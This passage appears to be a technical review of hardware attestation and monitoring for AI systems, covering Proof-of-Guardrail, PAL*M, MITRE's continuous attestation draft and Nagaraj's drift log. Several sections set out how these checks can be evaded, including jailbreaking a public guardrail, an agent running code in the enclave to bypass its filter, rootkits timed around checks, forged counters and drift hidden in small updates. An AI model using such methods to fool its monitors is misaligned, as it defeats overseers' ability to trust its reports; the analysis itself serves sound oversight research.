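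Jin and colleagues allow *d* to cover only the response where the input doesn't matter, and their demonstration, a Telegram chatbot, does this. Leaving out the input weakens the proof. Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a new cryptocurrency. The developer could instead ask the agent whether to keep an emergency fund, receive "Yes, that is a sensible step" with a valid proof, and send that answer and proof to the user. Including *x* in the hash would prevent this. It would also let users add a random number to their question to serve as a nonce.

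### Tampering trials, delay and cost

The prototype uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and send messages on its owner's behalf, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. The prototype also runs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Jin and colleagues tried three kinds of tampering. They edited a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, and the measurement failed to match in all 10. They changed a random byte of the attestation document in 100 trials and the response in another 100, and verification failed every time. Each trial altered something that a hash or signature covers, so the results confirm that the software works as designed but don't measure how well it resists a clever attacker.

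The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. In one test, the content filter's average time rose from 421 to 547 milliseconds, and response generation rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Creating the attestation took another 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5, a delay that a chatbot user would hardly notice.

The server used for the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 server that is enough for OpenClaw alone. That is roughly $138 a month instead of $7.50. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold an operating system and all supporting software in memory. A developer who already rents a large server would see a smaller increase.

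### A check that ran and a check that was right

The content filter in these tests was Llama Guard 3-8B, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe content in examples from ToxicChat. The other 46% or so would pass the filter with valid proofs, because the guardrail did run in a genuine enclave, with the correct measurement and a matching hash, even though it misclassified the content.

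False alarms are also a problem, especially for a supervisor who wants to use the share of flagged items as a risk indicator. Only 59% of the items that Llama Guard flagged were unsafe, and it flagged about 11% of the safe ones. Together these figures imply that about 23% of the test items were unsafe and that the filter flagged about 21%, so the indicator looks accurate only because missed items and false alarms nearly cancel out.

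They stop cancelling out when unsafe content is rarer. If 100 of 10,000 items are unsafe, the same filter catches 54 of them and wrongly flags 1,089 safe ones. The signed indicator would be 11.4% when the true share is 1%. A supervisor who knows the filter's error rates can correct for them. Let *q* be the flagged share, *t* the share of unsafe items that the filter catches, and *a* the share of safe items that it wrongly flags. The true share *p* follows from:

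```
q = t·p + a·(1 − p)
p = (q − a) / (t − a)
```

With *q* = 11.4%, *t* = 54% and *a* = 11%, this gives an estimate of about 1% unsafe items. No signature covers the false-alarm rate *a*. If it were really 10% on live traffic, the same *q* would mean that about 3% of items were unsafe, three times as many.

A better guardrail misses fewer harmful responses. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many guardrails on a common set of benchmarks. Llama Guard 3-8B again caught 54% of harmful responses, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 83% on its strict setting and 74% on its loose one. It would therefore miss 17 or 26 of every 100. The difference between the two settings is a good reason to include the guardrail's configuration in the code measurement, as Jin and colleagues do.

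A guardrail's measured error rate also depends on who tests it. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flags that were correct. For Llama Guard 3-8B on ToxicChat, Jin and colleagues report an F1 of 0.56 and Liu and colleagues 0.54. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report 0.30 in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They built a competing guardrail, and they caution that a surprisingly low score may come from their test software or the benchmark. A supervisor therefore can't just put one published error rate into the formula.

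In the prototype, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The program *f* sent each text to OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to hosted models, and acted on the verdict it received. If a host substituted a cheaper filter, *m* would not change. Jin and colleagues point out that *f* can verify that it has reached the genuine service, and they leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that service. Moving the filter into the enclave would remove the dependence on OpenRouter, but Schnabl and colleagues got fewer than two tokens a second from a model of this size in the same kind of enclave. A GPU enclave would help, as would a smaller filter, such as the one with 0.6 billion parameters that Oblakov and colleagues built.

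### Developers who attack their own guardrail

Average error rates don't measure how well a filter works against someone trying to get past it. The scheme requires the guardrail to be public, so a dishonest developer can test wordings against a private copy until one passes, and then have the agent use it. If each attempt at an unsafe message independently had a 46% chance of passing, the developer would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through in five attempts. With a filter that catches 83% of unsafe messages, reaching the same chance would take about 16 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer who learns from each failure would probably need fewer.

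Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail by wording its output to trick the filter, and then misleads users with false advice under a valid proof. They warn against reading or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

The agent might also attack the program around the guardrail. OpenClaw can run code, and the hardware doesn't measure the private agent. If the agent executed commands inside the enclave, it could bypass the filter and perhaps request a signature for any text. Jin and colleagues suggest that *f* should accept only written instructions from the developer, not executable code. Sahara AI, where several of the researchers work, says in its announcement *ClawGuard* that the proof guarantees "honesty about what is running", assuming that the agent can't execute commands this way. Even under that assumption, the claim is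 too strong for a guardrail that runs on somebody else's server.

Their remedy for weak guardrails is for users to insist on proofs for guardrails that the community regards as best practice, based on research, shared benchmarks and testers' attempts to break them. Most users won't evaluate a filter themselves, so they would rely on this collective judgement. It would help against developers who choose a weak filter to get an easy proof. It does less against deliberate evasion, since attackers have the most reason to learn to fool a filter that everyone uses. But a harmful response with a valid proof would be evidence that a known version of the guardrail failed, and users could collect such cases to find out how often it fails in practice.

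### One score or many checks

A signed benchmark score measures a model's average behavior on the auditor's questions on the day of the test. It doesn't show whether a particular reply is safe. The score is also tied to exact weights, so the developer has to repeat the audit after any further training. With Proof-of-Guardrail, by contrast, each response gets a valid proof even if the developer rewrites the agent's instructions every day, but the proofs contain no information about how often the agent tries to say something harmful.

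The two systems also differ in who would notice an omission. A user who expects a proof with every response can reject any response that lacks one, without knowing what the developer sends to other people. A regulator who wants the rate of unsafe responses across the whole service can't check that the proofs cover every response, because they don't show how many responses went out without one. Neither system measures a rate over live traffic. To do that, the measured program would have to keep totals and sign them at intervals, which is closer to the continuous reporting that the US research organisation MITRE has proposed.

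### Attesting other steps in a model's life

The benchmark audit and the guardrail check are both examples of property attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement that a known operation turned certain inputs into certain outputs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends it to most of the steps in building and using a large language model: preparing data, training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), quantisation, evaluation, single replies and whole chat sessions. An earlier system, Laminator, could do this only for simpler models on an ordinary processor, while PAL\*M covers the processor and the GPU together. For an evaluation, PAL\*M includes a hash of the score in the signed data, which avoids the gap in the Attestable Audits pseudocode.

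Training data needed a new solution. The dataset may be too large for the enclave's memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls, and training reads its records in random order. An ordinary hash would come out differently for every order. PAL\*M instead converts each record *dᵢ*, together with its position *i*, into a large number, and multiplies these numbers modulo a large prime *q*:

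```
H = h(d₁, 1) · h(d₂, 2) · ... · h(dₙ, n)   mod q
```

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so *H* is the same however training shuffles the data. The position is meant to reveal when an operator serves one record in place of another.

This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, which is little compared with training. In one test it lengthened a training run from 401 to 425 minutes. The overhead is proportionally larger for single replies, because the enclave has to hash the entire model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the single-prompt test took 43.3 seconds, up from 14.5. A session of 50 prompts, which needs only one hash, took 256 seconds, up from 227.

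Verifiers can link the signed statements into a chain. A proof of fine-tuning and a proof of inference together show that a given reply came from a model fine-tuned on a given dataset. The chain identifies the dataset by its hash, but someone still has to judge whether the data were suitable. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to check that an attacker who controls the host machine can't forge a statement undetected. They exclude physical attacks such as tapping the memory bus and assume that the hardware keeps its secrets; an attacker who stole a signing key could forge every statement in the chain.

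## MITRE's framework for continuous signed reports

Most attestation checks a machine only once, when it starts. An AI server may then run for weeks, and if an intruder loads new code or alters the kernel during that time, the start-up measurements will still match.

A group led by MITRE wants machines to repeat the checks for as long as they run and send out a signed verdict each time. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) describe the components, messages and rules this would require. Some of them work for Fr0ntierX, which develops a platform for running cloud software in enclaves, or for Invary, which provides technology for checking a running kernel. Both companies would benefit if others adopted the framework, but *PS-UIE* (2026), a paper on protected virtual machines, also argues that attestation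 at launch establishes only initial trust, and that later changes can move a machine out of the state the verifier approved.

MITRE (2026) released version 0.9.6 of its draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* for public review on 16 July 2026. According to the draft, MITRE took comments until 31 August and will use them in the next revision. No newer version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the details below may still change.

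### Six roles

The framework divides the work among six roles, and one component may fill several of them:

- The target machine is the enclave in which the customer's software runs, for example an AI model.
- The measurement gatherer collects evidence about the target machine from inside the enclave.
- The reference gatherer fetches the expected values from software vendors and other trusted suppliers.
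- The appraiser compares the evidence with the expected values and reaches a verdict.
- The publisher signs the verdict and sends it out.
- The enterprise validator receives the verdict and acts on it, for example by blocking traffic or withdrawing decryption keys.

The measurement gatherer, appraiser and publisher form most of the reporter, and the validator acts as the supervisor. In Birkholz and colleagues' scheme, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, which may be far away. Spina and colleagues move most of the verifier into the enclave, or to a more privileged level of the same protected hardware. They do this because a thorough kernel check may read gigabytes of memory, which is too much to send out every minute. The raw evidence would also reveal which programs are running and how the kernel arranges its memory, and the enclave protects the appraisal from interference.

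The supervisor therefore never sees the evidence. If the hash of a kernel table is wrong, the supervisor learns that the machine failed but doesn't get the hash. If the verdict is PASS, the supervisor can't repeat the comparison, or even confirm that the appraiser made one.

Spina and colleagues describe four groups who might use the verdicts, none of them regulators: the cloud provider, the customer who rents a virtual machine, the operator of the application, and the end user. The application operator sees the most evidence and sets the policy for how the running software may behave. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) generally treats the customer's policy as the source of truth. This suits a company that distrusts its cloud provider, but a regulator who distrusts the company would have to write or approve the policy and would also need a way to detect machines the company never enrolled.

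### Three layers and one verdict

The evidence comes in three layers, and the runtime layer has two parts. Some of the evidence concerns system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel, for instance to open a file.

| Layer | What the appraiser wants to know | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine enclave with approved firmware? | A report signed by the processor, firmware versions, proof that debugging is off |
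| Image | Is the loaded software what the baseline lists? | Hashes of programs, vendors' signatures, an inventory of components |
| Runtime: kernel | Has anyone altered the kernel since start-up? | A hash of the system call table, the list of loaded kernel modules |
| Runtime: applications | Are the programs behaving as expected? | New processes, network connections, the pattern of system calls |

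The platform and image layers can only pass or fail. The runtime layer can also return ALERT, which lets an operator record unusual behaviour for a while before deciding what should count as a failure. A FAIL in any layer makes the overall verdict FAIL, and the validator revokes trust at once. An ALERT with no FAIL gives an overall ALERT, and the machine keeps its permissions. If the baseline for an eight-GPU server requires GPU attestation, one failed GPU fails the whole machine.

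The result covers only the layers that the operator has activated. The Hardware profile includes only the platform layer, the Workload profile adds the image layer, and the Full profile includes all three. A PASS under the Workload profile therefore involves no check of the running kernel or the programs' behaviour, which is the gap the framework was designed to close.

At the image layer, vendors set the expected values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software. The customer's administrators cannot override these values, so an administrator with valid credentials can't approve a doctored kernel. The operator still supplies the values for its own applications, which would normally include the program that flags unsafe outputs.

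After a FAIL verdict, Spina and colleagues recommend withdrawing the machine's decryption keys, so that it "effectively becomes inert", and setting up a replacement from scratch. This may not stop an AI model immediately, because a server that has already decrypted the model's weights could keep answering requests from memory until somebody cuts its connection or shuts it down.

### One signed event

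The publisher sends each verdict as a short message. An example with invented values might look like this:

```
target       server-17
status       PASS
counter      4,812
timestamp    14:00:00
signature    over the four lines above, with the publisher's key
```

The publisher creates its signing key inside an enclave or a similarly protected environment. The attestation evidence contains a hash of the matching public key, so the validator can confirm where the signing key is held before accepting any messages. The validator then checks each message's signature and uses the timestamp to determine the message's age.

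The counter prevents anyone from reusing old messages. It increases with every event, and the validator rejects any event whose counter is not higher than the last one it accepted. If event 4,813 reports a FAIL and someone then resends event 4,812 with its PASS, the old signature is still valid, but the validator rejects the message because 4,812 is lower than 4,813. When a machine restarts, its counter also restarts, and the validator must discard its earlier trust in the machine and require a complete new attestation. A validator can also request the current status at any time and include a nonce, which the publisher returns in its signed answer.

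The supervisor needs to know which layers were active, how often the checks run and what the kernel check can't detect, but the four signed fields don't include this information. Spina and colleagues require operators to disclose it in metadata that accompanies the verdicts, but they don't list the metadata among the things the signature covers. If an implementation signed only the four fields, anyone relaying the messages could relabel a Workload PASS as a Full one. Adding a hash of the metadata to the signed fields would prevent this.

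The publisher can also sign a more detailed statement that the machine meets a particular security requirement. MITRE's *Annex A Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026) gives the format, which includes the requirement, the supporting evidence, the layers the evidence came from and a period of validity. It recommends a period of one reporting interval. The method works only for technical requirements. MITRE found that the framework provides relevant evidence for about 21 of the 110 requirements in a standard for US defence contractors. The format has no field for a measured value, so it would have to be extended to report a figure such as 0.4% of outputs flagged.

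### How long a failure can stay hidden

By default, the machine repeats the runtime checks every 60 seconds. The recommended silence window, after which missing reports count as a failure, is twice that interval, or 120 seconds. Suppose an intruder alters the kernel one second after a successful check, in a way that the next check will detect. The delay in learning of the change depends on whether the host (the computer and network outside the enclave) lets the report through.

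| Time | Reports get through | Host blocks the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Check passes, PASS arrives | Check passes, PASS arrives |
| 14:00:01 | Intruder alters the kernel | Intruder alters the kernel |
| 14:01:00 | Check finds the change, FAIL arrives | Check finds the change, host drops the FAIL |
| 14:02:00 | | Silence window ends, supervisor stops trusting the machine |
| Delay | 59 seconds | 119 seconds |

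If the intruder acts immediately after the check, the delays approach 60 and 120 seconds, plus the time needed to measure the machine and deliver the message. A server that handles 50,000 requests a minute would answer almost 100,000 in the longer period. The exposure grows in proportion to the interval. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that repeats its attestation about every 72 minutes. A change to that system could go unreported for that long, or for 144 minutes if a supervisor applied the same rule about silence.

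A host can extend the 120-second wait by delaying messages. Suppose the 14:01:00 check also passes, the intruder attacks just afterwards, and the host delays the PASS until 14:01:59. A supervisor who starts a new 120-second count when the message arrives will wait until 14:03:59, almost three minutes after the attack. Counting from the signed timestamp would end the wait at 14:03:00. This works only if the host can't influence the enclave's clock, so a query with a nonce is safer.

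The framework also has two timers that could run one after the other. The publisher waits 120 seconds for evidence from the target machine before it reports a failure, and the supervisor waits for messages from the publisher. If the publisher keeps sending messages while the target machine sends no evidence, and the host cuts the publisher off just before the 120 seconds are up, the supervisor's wait only begins then. If both windows are 120 seconds, the total wait approaches four minutes. A supervisor can avoid this by counting from the latest evidence instead of the latest message.

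With a short window, a two-minute network fault looks the same as an attack. Replacing a machine after every such fault would be expensive for a busy service, so its operator would probably press for a longer window.

These limits apply only if the next check finds the change. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, point out that an intruder may insert a rootkit (malicious code that hides in the kernel) and remove it before the next measurement. If checks ran exactly every 60 seconds, the intruder could keep the rootkit in place for most of each minute and remove it before each check. Every verdict would be PASS, and the attack could continue indefinitely.

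Checks at unpredictable times would make this harder. Spina and colleagues recommend that implementations also support on-demand checks, which a supervisor could request at random. But an intruder who notices the request may still have time to restore the kernel. Thomas and colleagues accept that an attacker can repair the kernel quickly, but they exclude attackers who can also corrupt it quickly at times chosen to fit the attestation schedule. Three of them also helped write the MITRE framework.

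### The lying publisher

In what Spina and colleagues call the lying publisher problem, a compromised publisher could suppress a FAIL, resend an old PASS or alter the evidence. The counter protects against resent messages. Against the other two attacks, they propose that the publisher forward evidence signed by the enclave, that the validator distrust a silent publisher, and that a public transparency log record the verdicts.

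Forwarding signed evidence works when the publisher can't produce the signature itself. The platform report meets this condition because the processor signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. But that report contains the measurements from start-up. The result of the latest kernel check reaches the supervisor as the word PASS or FAIL in the event, which the publisher signs itself.

The supervisor therefore checks the publisher's signature but, as far as the draft specifies, not one from the appraiser. Spina and colleagues sometimes refer to signed appraisal results, but their table of keys includes a publisher key for the validator to check and no key for the appraiser. In a system built from that table, a compromised publisher could receive a FAIL, write PASS, add the next counter value and sign the result, and all of the validator's checks would succeed.

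To fix this, the appraiser can sign the verdict, the counter and the time with its own key, and the supervisor can check that signature as well. How much this helps depends on who else can use the key. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024), written by researchers then at MITRE, gives the example of a kernel component that measures a virus checker and finds it corrupted. If the result passes through the virus checker on its way out, the virus checker can change it. If the kernel component first signs the result with a key that the virus checker can't use, any change will invalidate the signature.

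The paper assumes that all components in the same protected part of a system can use its signing key, so a signature doesn't protect against tampering by another component in that part. Under this assumption, the researchers prove that almost every measurement leaves some opportunity for tampering before it reaches the outside. A designer can only confine that opportunity to the part of the system where the measurement was made. The Coq proof checker has verified their results.

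The MITRE framework allows an appraiser to share an enclave with the software it examines or to run at a higher privilege level on the same hardware. If they share an enclave, a compromised publisher might obtain the appraiser's signature too, so a second signature would add little. An appraiser at the higher privilege level could keep its key out of the publisher's reach. A supervisor should therefore ask for both the second signature and an appraiser that runs at the higher level.

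Distrust on silence catches a publisher that withholds bad news, but not one that signs a false PASS every minute. MITRE concedes that no cryptographic method can force a compromised publisher to report a breach. The supervisor also has to run its own timer. In one version of the rule, the publisher announces when a machine has fallen silent, and a compromised publisher could withhold that announcement.

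Spina and colleagues write that a discrepancy between the publisher's messages and the log would prove the lie "publicly and irrefutably", but the draft doesn't specify which component writes to the log. If the publisher does, it can send a false PASS and log the same result, leaving no discrepancy. If the appraiser writes its own entries, anyone who compares the records will find FAIL in the log where the supervisor received PASS. The host could still block the appraiser's entries, so a missing entry would have to count as a warning. Whichever component writes to the log, a publisher that sends PASS to the regulator and FAIL to the operator risks exposure, because at least one of the messages would contradict the public record.

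### A compromised gatherer or appraiser

The framework's threat tables include a publisher that falsifies its output, but not a gatherer or appraiser that does so. Yet the gatherer and appraiser matter more here than in a scheme where the evidence leaves the enclave, because the supervisor cannot repeat their work.

A compromised gatherer supplies false input, which leads an honest appraiser to the wrong verdict. Kernel checks are especially vulnerable because they often depend on the kernel they are checking. Thomas and colleagues built a system that uses LKIM, which looks for signs of tampering in a running Linux kernel. The current version of LKIM gets its information through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. A rootkit designed to deceive LKIM could recognise its queries and return false answers. Thomas and colleagues consider this attack difficult and do not require their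 system to withstand it.

The framework relies on eBPF sensors for much of its runtime evidence. Fuhriman (2026), head of operations at Invary, reports in *MITRE's New Framework* that the company has tested systems in which someone had silently disabled the eBPF program that recorded system calls, and the malicious activity then went undetected. Invary sells protection against such attacks, and Fuhriman gives no figures for how often they succeed.

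Spina and colleagues also acknowledge that an intruder with enough privileges can redirect kernel functions by attaching hooks to them, without changing the system call table or the list of modules. An implementation that doesn't search for such hooks must disclose this in its metadata.

It is better to measure the kernel from outside. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) describes systems in which each layer produces evidence about the layers above it, because deeper components are usually better protected. Older versions of LKIM worked this way. They ran in a separate virtual machine with read-only access to the kernel, and even a sophisticated rootkit couldn't falsify what they read. Thomas and colleagues recommend returning to this design. The slowdown is unlikely to prevent frequent checks, since attestation slowed their system by only about 1.3%.

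An intruder who controls the kernel only briefly may still do lasting damage by copying a key. Thomas and colleagues advise against making attestation depend on any secret that a temporary break-in could expose. They keep their signing key in a TPM, which uses it only if the machine started with the approved software. But their system still has to store a secret that authorises use of the key, and an intruder in the kernel might find it.

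The MITRE framework lets the publisher keep its key in the enclave's memory and advises against changing it before the next restart. If a brief compromise exposed that key, the thief could sign false verdicts until the restart, perhaps for weeks. The thief could also block genuine reports by sending a false PASS with a very high counter, such as 1,000,000. The validator would then reject the genuine publisher's next FAIL as an old message, because its counter would be far lower. A validator would detect this if it also treated large jumps in the counter as suspicious.

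An intruder may also change the appraiser's policy (the expected values, the list of active checks and the thresholds) without changing its program. Spina and colleagues warn that a misconfigured or tampered appraiser could issue false PASS verdicts "with full authority". They recommend including a hash of the policy in the evidence for the image layer.

The appraiser evaluates the image layer, so a compromised appraiser would be checking the hash of its own policy and could report a match. The hash would be more useful if a component outside the appraiser's control measured the policy, and the supervisor received the signed result and compared it with the hash of a previously approved policy. The supervisor would also have to read the policy to check whether, for example, the operator has set the application checks to raise an ALERT where a FAIL would be appropriate.

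### Weights, guardrails, data sources and drift

For AI systems, the framework adds checks to the image and runtime layers. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing them at every start would take too long. Spina and colleagues instead use authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has changed the encrypted file. A key service releases the decryption key only after the machine has passed attestation. Successful decryption shows that the file is intact, and a signature from the model's publisher identifies which model it is.

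The image layer also covers guardrails. The machine hashes the files that contain system prompts, filter rules and safety policies as it loads them. Spina and colleagues advise developers to keep these settings in separate files, so that a change to a single rule is visible in its own hash. The hash covers the files only as loaded. Rogers (2026) warns in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* that someone who compromises the host could alter a guardrail while the model appears to work normally. Rogers, Invary's chief executive, uses the example to argue for runtime checks.

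For AI systems that look up documents while they answer, the operator signs a list of permitted sources, and sensors in the kernel flag or block connections to any others. The sensors check where a connection goes but not the documents that come back, so a connection to a permitted database will pass even if somebody has planted false information there.

Model drift is the part closest to a risk indicator, but the draft leaves it largely undefined. Other tools would measure how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the tested version, and a future revision will define a format for the results. Until then, an implementation may feed these results into the runtime layer. The supervisor would see only their effect on the verdict, because the signed event cannot include a drift score. The publisher's signature also would not show how the outside tool calculated the score.

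The existing checks also work poorly for much AI software. Hashing programs as they load works best for compiled code, but many AI systems use Python and may fetch or generate code as they run. No standard yet exists for reporting what a GPU is doing, such as how it uses its memory. MITRE's *Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) adds that on managed cloud machines, evidence about the GPU currently has to go through a service run by the GPU's manufacturer. No cloud provider's attestation service yet offers the runtime checks or the publisher, so operators have to install both themselves. The group has left for future work both training across many machines and AI agents that attest to one another.

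### Declared risks

Several attacks remain possible even if every component works as intended. The host can shut down the machine or cut its connection. Attackers may discover new ways to extract secrets by observing how programs share a processor. The framework doesn't fix bugs in the customer's software and can only look for signs that someone has exploited them. An intruder can use credentials that the machine already holds until they expire or somebody revokes them.

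MITRE also excludes attacks that change a program's data without running new code. Its example is a flag in memory that marks a user as an administrator. A supervisor of AI would worry more about the counter behind a risk indicator. If an intruder changed that counter in memory from 2,500 flagged outputs to 200, the kernel would stay intact, no new process would appear and no unusual connection would open. The machine would keep its PASS while the reported share of unsafe outputs fell from 5% to 0.4%.

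The threat model assumes that the chips work as specified and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. It leaves protection against physical attacks to the cloud provider, which is reasonable when a company rents machines from someone else. But some AI developers run their own data centres, and there the framework would rely on the supervised company to guard the hardware that produces evidence about that company.

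MITRE has not formally tested the threat model against the catalogues of known attacks it draws on. It plans to build an open-source implementation and test the proposed defences on it. Until then, the best evidence comes from related systems such as the one Thomas and colleagues built, which has different components and faces a narrower set of attacks.

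## A tamper-evident record of a model's drift

MITRE's draft leaves measuring drift to outside tools. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) gives an explicit formula for drift and proposes a log in which any later changes to the entries can be detected. The proposal is for models that keep learning from everyday use after release. A signed test score for such a model soon goes out of date because it is tied to exact weights.

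Nagaraj writes for model risk management, in which banks have independent experts validate a model and then monitor it. Nagaraj cites US guidance from 2011, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and it sets no enforceable standards for the models it does cover, so it doesn't require any US bank to keep a record like the one Nagaraj describes.

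### Measuring drift from a model's answers

When the supervisor first approves the model, the two sides agree on a reference set: a fixed list of inputs and the probabilities the approved model assigns to each possible answer. After every update, the reporter runs the new version on the same inputs and compares its probabilities with those of the previous version.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive when they differ. With *p* for the old probabilities and *q* for the new ones:

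```
δ = Σ p · ln(p / q)          summed over all answers to all reference inputs
Δ = δ₁ + δ₂ + ... + δₜ       running total since the model was approved
```

Suppose the reference set contains one question with two possible answers, and an update moves the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2). The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069, which is about 0.037.

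The reporter sends a report only when the running total has grown by more than a set threshold since the last report. With a threshold of 0.1, two updates of this size add up to 0.073 and don't trigger a report. A third brings the total to 0.110, so the reporter sends one.

Nagaraj tested the indicator on a very small model, with 24 weights and three output classes, using a reference set of 80 inputs. In one simulation of 500 training steps with a threshold of 0.005, a slow-learning model sent 29 reports, a fast-learning one sent 128, and an unchanging one sent none. Sending no reports when nothing changes saves effort, but a supervisor then can't distinguish an unchanged model from a reporter that somebody has switched off. Regular heartbeat messages would solve this, as they do in MITRE's framework.

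Another simulation shows why the formula compares answers rather than weights. Nagaraj changed the weights by the same distance in two different directions. At a distance of 0.1, the divergence was 0.019 in one direction and 0.009 in the other. The ratio between the two divergences stayed near 2.3 for larger changes, so the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the models behave.

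### Why the running total is not a distance

The running total adds up movement, including movement that cancels out. In this example the model changes its answer, changes it back, and then changes it again:

| Update | Probabilities | Divergence from previous version | Running total | Divergence from approved model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9, 0.1 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
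| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.118 | 0.037 |

The third update triggers a report, although the model is no further from the approved version than it was after the first.

The opposite error, failing to report a large change, is more serious. For small updates, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so the divergences of many small steps add up to much less than that of one large step. Suppose the first probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If this happens in a single update, the divergence is 0.368. If the same final model is reached in 40 updates of 0.01 each, the running total is only about 0.011, and no report goes out.

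Nagaraj acknowledges that the running total gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how far the model has moved, and recommends reading it as a measure of activity. A supervisor who wants to know how far the model is from the approved version should compare the two directly.

Nagaraj includes such a comparison, using a second set of inputs that the supervisor keeps secret. In a simulation with 40 secret inputs, the small model trained for 30 steps at each of five learning rates. Its divergence from the approved model ranged from 0.000028 to 0.235. All five results exceeded the detection threshold of 0.000001, which Nagaraj set by adding tiny random changes to the weights.

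The simulation used the exact probabilities. A supervisor who sees only a chatbot's answers would have to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. With two possible answers, chance alone produces an apparent divergence of about 1/(2*n*) after *n* repetitions. Reducing that to 0.000001 would take half a million repetitions of a single question.

### The CUSUM alarm

A supervisor also needs a rule for deciding when an unusual run of updates deserves attention. Nagaraj uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control:

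```
C = max(0, previous C + δ − κ)
```

The allowance *κ* is the divergence the supervisor accepts as normal for one update. Updates smaller than *κ* reduce *C*, though never below zero, and larger ones increase it. The alarm goes off when *C* reaches a threshold. With an allowance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.05, updates of 0.005 keep *C* at zero. If the updates then jump to 0.037, *C* rises to 0.027 and 0.054, so the second large update sets off the alarm.

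Nagaraj proposes two thresholds. Reaching the lower one triggers 24 hours of shadow testing, in which the changed model runs alongside the system without affecting its decisions. If the higher one is reached, a person must give approval. The lower threshold could allow about one false alarm in 250 business days.

By a classical theorem, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any alarm with the same false-alarm rate when the quantity being added is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares a reading's probability after a change with its probability before. Nagaraj notes that δ − κ usually isn't such a ratio, so the alarm is only close to optimal.

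To test the alarm, Nagaraj ran 150 sequences of 5,000 ordinary updates, with an allowance of 0.000048 and a threshold of 0.005, and got no false alarms. Nagaraj then added a hidden drift starting at step 50. The alarm went off 7 steps later when the drift moved the weights by 0.02 per step, 1 step later at 0.05, and immediately at 0.10.

These cases were easy to detect because even the smallest drift must have produced divergences averaging more than ten times the allowance to reach the threshold so quickly. The alarm would take 105 steps to go off if each update had a divergence of exactly twice the allowance, and would never go off if each divergence stayed just below the allowance.

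Nagaraj describes the allowance in one place as the average divergence of ordinary updates and in another as the 95th percentile of that divergence. If the allowance is the average, increases and decreases in *C* balance out, and chance will eventually push *C* over any threshold. Using the 95th percentile makes false alarms rare, but the alarm misses more real drift.

Lecture notes from Auburn University describe CUSUM charts as primarily a way to detect gradual shifts. In a factory, the chart typically tracks a measurement such as the width of a part, so a slow change in width adds up. Nagaraj's version tracks the size of each update, which is closer to the model's speed than to its position. It detects a model that has started to change faster, but not one that keeps moving slowly in the same direction. Running CUSUM on the divergence from the approved model would be closer to the factory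 method.

### The hash chain

To stop the operator from rewriting the history afterwards, Nagaraj links the versions of the model in a chain of hashes. *Wₜ* stands for the weights after update *t*, and *Bₜ* for the batch of data used in that update:

```
h₀ = Hash(W₀)
hₜ = Hash(Wₜ, hₜ₋₁, Hash(Bₜ))
```

Each hash is an input to the next, so a change to an earlier version changes every hash from that version on. In a ten-step trial, Nagaraj altered the weights at step 3 by 0.01 and recomputed the chain. All eight hashes from step 3 to step 10 changed. A supervisor who already had the genuine tenth hash would notice the mismatch.

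The protection depends on the supervisor receiving a hash before the operator alters the history. The formula contains no secret key, so an operator who hasn't yet sent anything can alter the history and compute a new, consistent chain. An operator who has to send the latest hash every hour can rewrite at most an hour of history.

Checking the chain also requires the old weights. Nagaraj considers storing them all infeasible, and a thousand versions of a model with a trillion two-byte weights would fill two petabytes. If the formula used Hash(*Wₜ*) instead of *Wₜ*, the supervisor could check all the links from short hashes and request the full weights only for particular versions.

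The chain does not include the drift figure. An operator could change a reported δ from 0.037 to 0.003 without affecting any hash, and the supervisor would need both versions of the weights to find the error. Adding δ to the hashed data would prevent later changes, but it wouldn't show that the original figure was correct.

### Logs that erase their old keys

Entries written since the last delivery need another kind of protection. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a log that protects them by destroying its own keys. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it does the following:

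1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a short check value that nobody can produce without the key.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, and permanently erases the old one.

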